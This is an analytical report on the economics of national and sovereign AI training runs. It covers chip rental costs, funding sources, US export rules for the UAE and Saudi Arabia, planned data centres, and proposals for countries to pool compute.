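Small training runs achieve more only while other developers keep publishing models, methods and data. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports signs that this supply may be shrinking. Meta's AI chief said the company's Muse Spark model was not suitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max as available only through an online service. Kan and colleagues add that licences are getting stricter. For example, a company that earns more than $20 million a year from selling access to models must negotiate with Moonshot before offering Kimi K3.

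Companies have kept releasing open-weight models so far. By October, Mistral's charts of these models included Muse Spark Open, so Meta seems to have released some version after all. It scored only 6 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which suggests that companies may keep publishing models but hold back their best ones.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep offering the Nemotron collections. Kan and colleagues argue that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of the world's computing power, which could leave Nvidia with only two important customers. Free models and data help other companies become customers too. A sudden withdrawal of the collections is therefore unlikely, but South Korean developers depend on Nvidia for both chips and text.

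National developers could reduce the risk by publishing more for one another. MBZUAI in the UAE has released its training data and code. Others could share text in the same way, but that would not replace the strongest Chinese and American models as sources of synthetic text. If those models became unavailable, countries with experienced teams could still train models from scratch, but they would probably need more compute to get the same results, and the gap to the closed models would widen.

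## What does a run cost, and who pays?

At late-2026 prices, renting the chips to train SK Telecom's A.X K2 would cost about $6 million, and renting those for Mistral Large 4 would cost about $40 million. Several governments and companies could afford larger runs. But the full cost of making a model is several times the chip rental, and a run the size of Grok 4's would cost more than $1 billion in rental alone.

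### From chip-hours to dollars

The cost of a final run is the number of chips times the hours they ran times the hourly rent per chip. SK Telecom's plan of 512 chips for 70 days comes to about 860,000 chip-hours, and Mistral's 3,800 chips for about 60 days come to about 5.5 million.

A B200 rented for $6.94 an hour and an H100 for $3.10 on 21 November 2026, according to the chip rents listed on Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page. In August, the median posted price across 69 providers was $6.22 for a B200 and $3.38 for an H100, according to a survey cited by Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power. The table uses both sources where they cover the same chip.

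| Run | Chip-hours | Rent per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2, pretraining | 860,000 (B200) | $6.22 to $6.94 | $5.4 million to $6.0 million |
| K2-V2, pretraining | 3.6 to 6.0 million (H200) | $4.47 | $16 million to $27 million |
| Apertus 70B | 6 million (GH200) | $3.10 to $3.38 | $19 million to $20 million |
| Mistral Large 4 | 5.5 million (Grace Blackwell) | $6.22 to $7.98 | $34 million to $44 million |

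For Apertus, the table uses the price of an H100, the GPU inside each GH200. For Mistral, it uses the prices of the B200 and the newer B300, since complete Grace Blackwell systems may rent for more. The length of Mistral's run affects the cost estimate more than the choice of price does. If "roughly two months" meant anything from 45 to 75 days, the run cost between $26 million and $55 million.

### Why the same chip has several prices

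Rents changed a lot during 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the B200 at $3.68 an hour in April, and at that price the A.X K2 run would have cost only $3.2 million. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that some customers that year were paying Amazon $14 an hour for a B200 at short notice, which would have brought the cost to $12 million.

The length of the contract makes just as much difference. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that data-centre companies earned about $40 million a year per megawatt of capacity on contracts of three to six months, but $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. If B200 rents follow the same pattern, a developer with a five-year contract could have trained A.X K2 for $1.4 million to $2.8 million.

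Owning the chips is cheaper still for a developer that keeps them in use. Mistral borrowed about $60,000 per chip for its Blackwell order, which comes to $1.37 an hour over five years of continuous use, before electricity, staff and interest. A tenant paying the November rent for a B300, $7.59 an hour, would spend $60,000 in eleven months. Renting therefore suits a developer that wants one model, while buying suits one that expects to train continuously or serve many customers. The buyer takes the risk that rents will fall. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that sellers suddenly had more capacity than they could sell.

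These are market values, and each developer may have paid a quite different amount. SK Telecom rents out chips itself, so its cost was probably lower than the retail price.

### What the rent for the final run leaves out

Motif 3 is the best guide to what the rest of the work costs. Kan and colleagues estimate that all its computing, including experiments, cost about $15 million at September 2026 prices. That is plausible for the hardware. If Motif's 768 B200s ran for the five months between its admission to South Korea's competition and the model's release, they would have supplied 2.8 million chip-hours, at about $5.40 per chip-hour.

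If Motif's chips ran as efficiently as SK Telecom's, the main pretraining run took about 510,000 of those hours, or 18 percent, and cost about $2.8 million at the same hourly price. The other $12 million or so must have gone on experiments, post-training, failed attempts and idle time, but the split is unknown. If Motif's chips ran less efficiently, pretraining's share would be higher.

Upstage's figures are consistent with this. Renting the chip-hours for Solar Open 2 would cost $12 million to $14 million. If Upstage's pretraining was as efficient as SK Telecom's, it would account for less than a third of that cost.

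Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI also used most of its 2024 research computing for experiments. Copying published methods saves some of this work, but a developer still has to find out whether they suit its own data, software and chips.

Failed runs can be expensive too. Japan's NII abandoned its first attempt at training LLM-jp-3 172B, and could have been left without a model if it had budgeted only for the successful run.

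Chips also cost money between runs. Renting 512 B200s for a full year at the November price would cost $31 million, five times as much as renting them for the 70 days A.X K2 took. A developer could return the chips after the run, but it would then have none for post-training or for testing ideas for the next model.

Developers also have to pay for data and staff. South Korea's government spent about $45 million on shared data for the first round of its competition, more than seven times the rental value of the computing used to pretrain A.X K2. Many teams could reuse that data, so its full cost should not be assigned to one model. Salaries are harder to estimate because developers seldom publish them. A team of 30 at an average cost of $150,000 a person would cost $4.5 million a year, more than the estimated cost of Motif's pretraining run.

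A reasonable budget for a model like Motif 3 is therefore perhaps $20 million to $30 million, assuming the team can use free data and other developers' methods. That is still very cheap for a state.

### A run of 5e26 FLOP

Grok 4's estimated 246 million H100-hours would cost about $760 million at the November rental price, assuming the unusually high utilisation in Epoch AI's estimate. On B200s at $6.94 an hour, 5e26 FLOP would cost $1.1 billion at 40 percent utilisation and $1.8 billion at 24 percent. Switching from H100s to B200s saves almost nothing at these prices, because a B200 rents for 2.2 times as much and is about 2.3 times as fast.

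Published estimates are lower. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) uses Epoch AI's data to chart the cost of the most expensive known training run over time. That cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 and is now in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimates spread the hardware's purchase price over its working life and add the cost of energy. They therefore exclude the profit of a company renting out the hardware and the high rental prices of 2026, and they cover only some models.

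Much of the gap disappears at the rental prices of the time. In the first half of 2025, shortly before Grok 4 came out, SemiAnalysis found that H100s on one-year contracts cost $1.80 to $2.10 an hour. At those rates, Grok 4's chip-hours would have cost $440 million to $520 million. A fair estimate is thus about half a billion dollars for that run in 2025, and $1 billion to $2 billion for a newcomer renting chips for the same amount of computation in November 2026.

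The leading laboratories spend far more than either figure each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent just over 40 percent as much as OpenAI in 2025, and its quarterly spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second.

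A $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion run would take 2 to 4 percent of OpenAI's planned spending for 2026. In 2025, OpenAI spent about as much each day as it would cost to rent the compute that trained Mistral Large 4. At its planned 2026 rate, it would spend the rental cost of A.X K2's pretraining compute in about an hour.

### Four ways to pay

Developers outside the United States and China have paid for their chips in four main ways. The table gives one example of each and shows what the chips could do in a single 60-day run using all of them. Rents are as of November 2026.

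| Source of funds | Example | Chips | Possible 60-day run (FLOP) | Rental value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private equity and debt | Mistral, France | 13,800 GB300s ordered | 4.3e25 to 7.2e25 | $151 million |
| State grant of chip time | Motif, South Korea | 768 B200s | 2.1e24 to 3.6e24 | $8 million |
| Sovereign wealth | HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | 18,000 Blackwell chips planned | 5.0e25 to 8.4e25 | $180 million |
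| Public supercomputer | Apertus, Switzerland | 4,096 GH200s | 5.0e24 to 8.4e24 | $18 million |

Private money lets a company decide when to train, how large a model to build and whether to try again after a failure. Mistral can use the same chips for several generations of models and rent out any it does not need. But lenders charge interest whether or not the model succeeds, and they charge much more when they doubt the borrower's income. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) describes the difference at CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips. Nearly all its debt carries 7 percent interest because customers with top credit ratings have signed contracts for the chips. Investors who buy its ordinary bonds, which fund its next data centres, want 15 to 16 percent.

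Annual interest on a loan the size of Mistral's $830 million would be $58 million at 7 percent and $125 million at 15 percent. The difference would exceed the estimated rental cost of Large 4. The rate on Mistral's loan does not appear to be public, but having a state bank among the lenders may have made borrowing easier.

A grant of chip time lets a small team do work that investors would not yet fund. Motif's $15 million computing bill would have taken nearly all of the $17 million it had raised. But officials can withdraw the chips for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. Motif lost its support after the ministry eliminated it, and Kan and colleagues warn that the company may have to leave South Korea to find money and chips. A grant with an end date also encourages a team to choose a model it is sure it can finish.

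Sovereign wealth funds can pay for large clusters up front and wait years for a return. At Mistral's price per chip, the 18,000 chips HUMAIN expects would cost about $1.1 billion, a manageable sum for Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. But such a fund is still an investor, and it may earn more by renting chips to foreign companies than by training an Arabic model. HUMAIN has not documented a run anywhere near the size in the table.

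Developers who train on a public supercomputer do not need to raise money. The Apertus team used about $19 million worth of computing without investors, and it could publish everything because nobody expected a profit. The state had already paid for the machine, and other scientists had to wait to use it. This method works well for producing one model every year or two, but poorly for a company that needs to train, serve customers and improve its model continuously.

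### Does money explain the size of the runs?

Lack of money explains why none of these developers has tried to match the frontier. If the final run again took about a fifth of the computing bill, a model on the scale of Grok 4 would cost roughly $5 billion to $9 billion. That is well above Mistral's €3 billion funding round, and the upper figure exceeds the most Japan has promised Noetra over five years. The proportion may differ at that scale, since a developer need not enlarge every experiment along with the final run. But even half the estimated cost would be a dangerous bet for any company on this list.

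Money does little to explain the differences in training compute below about 1e25 FLOP. The rental value of A.X K2's pretraining was less than 2 percent of the estimated budget for South Korea's competition. A run of 1.2e25 FLOP, the best estimate for Mistral Large 4, would have cost $26 million to $43 million at the November B200 price. The competition's budget could have covered that several times over. South Korea, MBZUAI and Britain all chose to spread their chips over several teams, models or projects.

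A team also needs experience. One that has never trained a model with 1e24 FLOP would be reckless to start with 1e25, because it could not tell in advance which of its methods would fail at the larger size. It can learn faster by spending more on trials and better engineers, but the trials still take months.

Developers with enough money still cannot always get chips when they need them. SemiAnalysis recorded that H100s for immediate rent were sold out from February to April 2026, and Kan and colleagues think South Korea will find it easier to raise capital than to get the latest chips.

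### Why revenue from users matters

A model loses much of its value when better ones appear, so its developer soon has to pay for another. Investors and governments can pay for the first run, but they are less likely to pay for every later one if few people use the earlier models, particularly if each run is several times larger than the last.

Rapid revenue growth can quickly change what a developer can afford. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The higher rate equals $7.5 billion a quarter, more than the $6 billion Anthropic reportedly expected to spend on computing in the next quarter. The company still had salaries and other costs to pay, but its revenue could cover the computing for both serving current models and training new ones. Rapid growth also attracts investors, who pay for computing before the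 revenue arrives.

None of the national developers has income on that scale, and the market has become harder for sellers. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that chip rents rose in 2026 while the price of AI output plunged. He attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers used more tokens, but growth in their spending slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told him that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending growth the fastest.

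The average price users pay for a million tokens, weighted by each model's use, fell from 79 cents to 65 cents in the week to 21 November, according to Silicon Data. Some of the drop may reflect customers switching to cheaper models. To take in the $40 million it would cost to rent Large 4's chips, a developer would have to sell 51 trillion tokens at the earlier price or 62 trillion at the later one. Both figures ignore the cost of producing the tokens.

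Open weights make it harder to recover the cost of a run, because any cloud company can download the model and offer it at a lower price unless the licence forbids it. A developer can instead charge for adapting the model to a customer's own documents, or for running it on site for customers whose data may not leave the building. Governments can help without giving out more chips by becoming customers. A ministry that signs a five-year contract to use a domestic model gives its developer income for the next run and evidence of future income to show a lender.

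## Where do the chips come from, and will planned data centres allow larger runs?

Nearly all the national training runs used chips designed by American companies, mostly Nvidia. Fugaku-LLM, trained on Japanese processors, is the one clear exception. Companies and governments outside the United States and China are planning data centres that could support runs a hundred times the size of Mistral Large 4's. Most of these data centres have not been built yet, and their owners expect to rent much of the capacity to other companies.

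### How much computing power goes to everyone else?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries combined. CNAS put the combined US and Chinese share higher, at 90 percent, in a 2025 analysis that probably relied on the dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing power. Epoch AI's estimate is newer, uses customs records, and is probably more reliable.

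Epoch AI's headline figures do not divide the remaining 18 percent among countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts Europe's share at about 5 percent. That would leave about 13 percent for the Gulf states, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada and everyone else.

National developers control very little of this. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and 18 percent of that is 2.7 million. Mistral's order of 13,800 chips, Switzerland's Alps, Britain's Isambard-AI, MBZUAI's cluster and all the chips in South Korea's competition add up to about 61,000, or 2 percent of the 2.7 million.

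Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. Nvidia also supplies 45 percent of the government-backed infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. A government that builds its own data centre instead of renting from an American cloud company usually still depends on an American company for its chips.

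### Domestic chips

South Korea has two well-known designers of AI chips, Rebellions and FuriosaAI. Rebellions belonged to the consortium behind SK Telecom's A.X K1, but SK Telecom trained the model on Nvidia chips. Kan and colleagues judge that both designers trail Nvidia and the American company AMD in software, availability and the number of chips in use.

South Korea is much stronger in memory. SK Hynix makes the fast memory that AI chips need, and SK Telecom's planned data centre is expected to use Nvidia's Rubin systems with that memory. Kan and colleagues think closer ties with Nvidia could help South Korea get new chips, though the public announcement doesn't guarantee it priority or a fixed number of chips.

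Europe has a similar strength in ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, but European chip designers are small. Dale doubted that either France's SiPearl or Spain's Openchip would become more than a niche supplier. The EU wants to make 20 percent of the world's semiconductors by 2030, a goal that its own auditors called "deeply disconnected from reality". Canada's Tenstorrent and Britain's Graphcore also design AI chips, but Dale considered it risky to build a national system on them.

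Designing a competitive chip would remove only one dependency. Nvidia itself relies on Taiwan's TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC relies on ASML's machines.

### What the export rules allow in December 2026

The US government decides which foreign buyers may receive advanced American chips. It made deliveries to the UAE much easier on 10 July 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the country into Country Group A:5, whose members qualify for more exemptions from export licensing. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the group includes NATO countries and other allies. The UAE is its only member outside the international export control regimes.

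For AI chips, however, the UAE's new status helps only approved recipients, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains.

| Recipient | Position on advanced AI chips, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No licence needed |
| G42 and Core42, its subsidiary | No licence needed until April 2027 |
| Approved American companies in the UAE, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle | No licence needed |
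| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund | Licence needed, with a favourable review promised |
| Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones | Not covered by these approvals |
| Chinese-headquartered companies in the UAE | Licence needed |
| Saudi companies | Licence apparently still needed |

The approval for government agencies also excludes their contractors and the organisations they fund through grants, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. This could matter for MBZUAI, which the government funds. Neither MBZUAI nor the Technology Innovation Institute is among the approved companies, and it is unclear whether either counts as a government agency. If they don't, they could presumably still rent computing power from Core42 or an American cloud company.

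Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* says that G42's approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise. That date is 270 days after the rule took effect. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) says that G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 10 April 2027. If that brought G42 under American control, its Jais models would count as American by the same rule that makes Google DeepMind's models American.

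Under a preliminary agreement in 2025, Nvidia would supply the UAE with 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them to G42. If G42 trained a model on 100,000 current Blackwell chips for 90 days, it could use between 4.7e26 and 7.8e26 FLOP at 24 to 40 percent utilisation, about as much as was used to train Grok 4 or somewhat more. Export rules would not prevent a very large Emirati run as long as the approval lasted and Nvidia delivered the chips.

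Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the approval, citing reported concerns that American technology could reach China. The rules still require a licence for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if its data centre is in the UAE, according to Mondaq, a legal news site.

Saudi Arabia did not join the UAE in Country Group A:5. HUMAIN plans to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, and it probably needs American permission for each large delivery. molodetz.nl's *Geopolitical Race*, a less reliable source, reports that the Commerce Department authorised 70,000 GB300 chips for Saudi Arabia and the UAE in November 2025, but does not give each country's share.

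### Located in a country, owned there, or available for a run

The chips in a country may belong to foreign companies, and even a count of domestically owned chips does not show how many a model developer can use at once. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make a similar distinction between where a company has its headquarters and where it operates. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, for example, but operations on Swiss territory account for only one. Liu and Turobov add that neither hosting a company's headquarters nor hosting its operations is enough to give a government control.

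Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They have data centres in many countries, so some of the 18 percent outside the United States and China must belong to them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in the emirate, at least as many as Mistral used to train Large 4. The American company Oracle operates the cloud, which is mainly for running government services. Emirati developers may get some time on it, but they cannot count on it for a two-month training run.

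India's national pool is similar. Its chips are spread across many companies' data centres, so no developer could use them all for one run.

### What is running and what is only planned

The table lists the largest plans. The EU's plan specifies a number of chips, so its power is calculated from the 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts per chip at Mistral's sites.

| Plan | Power | Due | Owner or builder | Intended users | State in late 2026 |
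|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's European sites | Up to 1 GW | 2030 | Mistral | Mistral and corporate customers | Almost none built |
| South Korea, first phase | 8.4 GW | 2029 | SK Group, GS Group and Naver | Korean companies and probably foreign AI developers | Three active sites, planned to total 4.4 GW |
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | In stages | G42 and American partners | Largely OpenAI and other American companies | First large section under construction |
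| Five EU gigafactories | About 1.3 to 1.6 GW | Originally 2027 | Public and private investors | European developers and researchers | No sign that any is running |

Mistral is raising money for its plan by selling computing power before it exists. Its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* describes European Compute Units, which customers buy now and can later spend on any of Mistral's computing products. Stanciuc's *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (2026) reports that customers commit for about five years and cannot leave early. The first five customers are ASML, Amadeus (travel technology), Capgemini (consulting), CMA CGM (shipping) and Caisse des Dépôts (a French state financial institution).

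These commitments should help Mistral borrow, but it will owe customers part of the new capacity. They are weaker evidence of demand than they look, because ASML is also a large investor in Mistral and Caisse des Dépôts is state-owned.

South Korea's plan is the largest in the table. Companies announced in July 2026 that they would invest $919 billion to build 8.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2029 and 18.4 by 2035. SK Group would build 5 gigawatts of the first phase, GS Group 2.4 and Naver 1. Kan and colleagues expect the companies to sell much of the capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI, but note that South Korea could redirect some of it to its own developers.

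The 3,000 B200s promised to the remaining teams in the national competition need only about 8 megawatts, a thousandth of the first phase's power. A very small share of that phase would therefore be enough to transform the competition.

In February 2025, the EU announced plans for gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each. Investors and public bodies submitted 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 possible sites in 16 countries. At 24 to 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 Blackwell chips could perform as much computation in 90 days as G42's yearly share of the Emirati order. But nobody seems to have promised any one developer a whole gigafactory for that long, and shared EU supercomputers have rarely been allocated that way.

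Europe 2031 forecasts that the continent's AI data centres will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 21 gigawatts in 2031. This assumes that most announced projects go ahead, and some may never be built. Even at 21 gigawatts, Europe would have only slightly more than 5 percent of the world total, because other regions are building just as quickly. Mistral's full gigawatt would be about 0.3 percent of the 370 gigawatts forecast worldwide, roughly the share that its current chip order represents today.

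Japan's planned cluster in Sakai is smaller than any of these, but Noetra, a domestic developer, is meant to train on it. It may therefore increase the size of national runs more than a bigger site that rents most of its chips to OpenAI.

### What could 100 megawatts train?

If a country reserved 100 megawatts for one developer, that would be enough to power between 31,000 and 38,000 Blackwell chips at the same 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts per chip. Kan and colleagues' figure of less than 2 megawatts for Motif's 768 B200s is consistent with the lower rate.

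Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5e15 FLOP/s, and 90 days is 7.8 million seconds. At full speed, the chips could perform between 6.1e26 and 7.5e26 FLOP in that time. The realistic total ranges from 1.5e26 FLOP, with the lower chip count and 24 percent utilisation, to 3.0e26 FLOP, with the higher count and 40 percent utilisation.

The world's 15 million H100-equivalents need 10 gigawatts. At that rate, 100 megawatts would power up to 150,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 79,000 to 97,000 in this example. The first estimate is probably higher because the 10 gigawatts cover only the chips, not servers and cooling.

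A training run of 1.5e26 to 3.0e26 FLOP would use 12 to 25 times as much compute as Mistral Large 4, about 90 to 180 times as much as A.X K2, and 30 to 60 percent as much as Grok 4. If a site capable of such a run were ready today, it would bring any of these countries closer to the frontier than at any time since 2024.

The site would take time to build, however, and the largest training runs would keep growing in the meantime. The next table gives two forecasts, both starting from 1e27 FLOP in December 2026, the size reported for GPT-6 Astra. One uses the long-run growth rate of fivefold a year. The other uses 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the computing power of newly sold chips has grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

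| Opening date | Frontier at fivefold growth | 100 MW run as a share | Frontier at 2.5-fold growth | 100 MW run as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 1.0e27 | 1/7 to 1/3 | 1.0e27 | 1/7 to 1/3 |
| December 2027 | 5.0e27 | 1/34 to 1/17 | 2.5e27 | 1/17 to 1/8 |
| December 2028 | 2.5e28 | 1/170 to 1/84 | 6.3e27 | 1/43 to 1/21 |

If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year for two years, the 100-megawatt run would then be no closer to the frontier than Mistral Large 4 is now. Matching the frontier at that point, 2.5e28 FLOP, in a 90-day run would take 8.4 gigawatts of current chips even under the more favourable assumptions, equal to the entire first phase of South Korea's plan.

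These ratios are somewhat pessimistic, because a site opening in 2028 would have newer chips that do more work per watt. Fivefold growth is also unlikely to last much longer. If the largest runs keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips, each one has to use a larger share of that supply or run for longer. At fivefold growth, the largest run at the end of 2030 would be about 6e29 FLOP. Current chips would need around 200 gigawatts to finish it in 90 days, which is more than half of what Europe 2031 forecasts for the whole world in 2031.

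Mistral's gigawatt would allow a run ten times as large as the 100-megawatt example, or 1.5e27 to 3.0e27 FLOP. If all of it opened at the end of 2029 and Mistral used it for one run, that run would be between 1/86 and 1/42 of the frontier at fivefold growth, and between 1/11 and 1/5 at 2.5-fold growth. At the slower rate, Mistral would regain substantial ground, but it would have to withhold that capacity from its customers for three months.

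### Could several countries train one model together?

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that countries outside the United States and China pool their resources. It compares training a model to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries can share that cost. Each country can then run the model on its own machines, with its own data, and pay only for its own use.

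Japan's programme for Noetra, Canada's investment in Cohere, the IndiaAI Mission, Britain's Sovereign AI fund and South Korea's competition add up to about $9.5 billion if each government spends the maximum. This is slightly more than the top of the $5 billion to $9 billion range estimated for developing a model on the scale of Grok 4. But the money is spread over several years, and much of it is for robots, applications and small companies. The governments would have to give up most of their national projects to pay for a joint project.

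The article also mentions existing computers, including Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000 GPUs. If its GPUs are about as fast as H100s, Jupiter, Alps, Isambard-AI, the Korean competition's chips and Mistral's order total about 82,000 H100-equivalents. In 90 days they could perform 1.5e26 to 2.5e26 operations, about as many as the 100-megawatt site.

Training one model across all these machines would be difficult because chips in an ordinary training run constantly exchange results, and links between countries are far slower than those inside a data centre. France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are studying federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only updates to the model. This would keep sensitive data at each site, but the collaboration is still research and has not shown that the method works for a run of 1e26 FLOP. Every machine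 in the pool also has other users.

Pooling money for a single site would avoid the technical problem but create a political one, because every partner would want the site, its jobs and its contracts. The article suggests a few core facilities, with costs and benefits shared through funding, equipment and licences. It cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Both show that countries can cooperate for decades, but a particle accelerator stays useful for much longer than an AI model. If a partnership took three years to agree on a site, its planned run might no longer be large enough.

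The partners would also disagree about the model itself. They would have to settle how much of the training text should be in each language, whether to publish the parameters, and whether armies could use the model. Companies such as Mistral and Cohere might not want to help a publicly funded competitor.

The article is optimistic about staffing and reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people from those countries who now work for American companies, so a joint project could probably hire far fewer. Good pay and a very large cluster might attract some of them, but American companies can already offer both.

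A joint project would also depend on American chips. A group of allies might bargain more effectively than one country, particularly if it included South Korea, which makes the memory, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the chips. But those countries would have to be willing to use their position against the United States, and their companies earn much of their money from the American chip industry.
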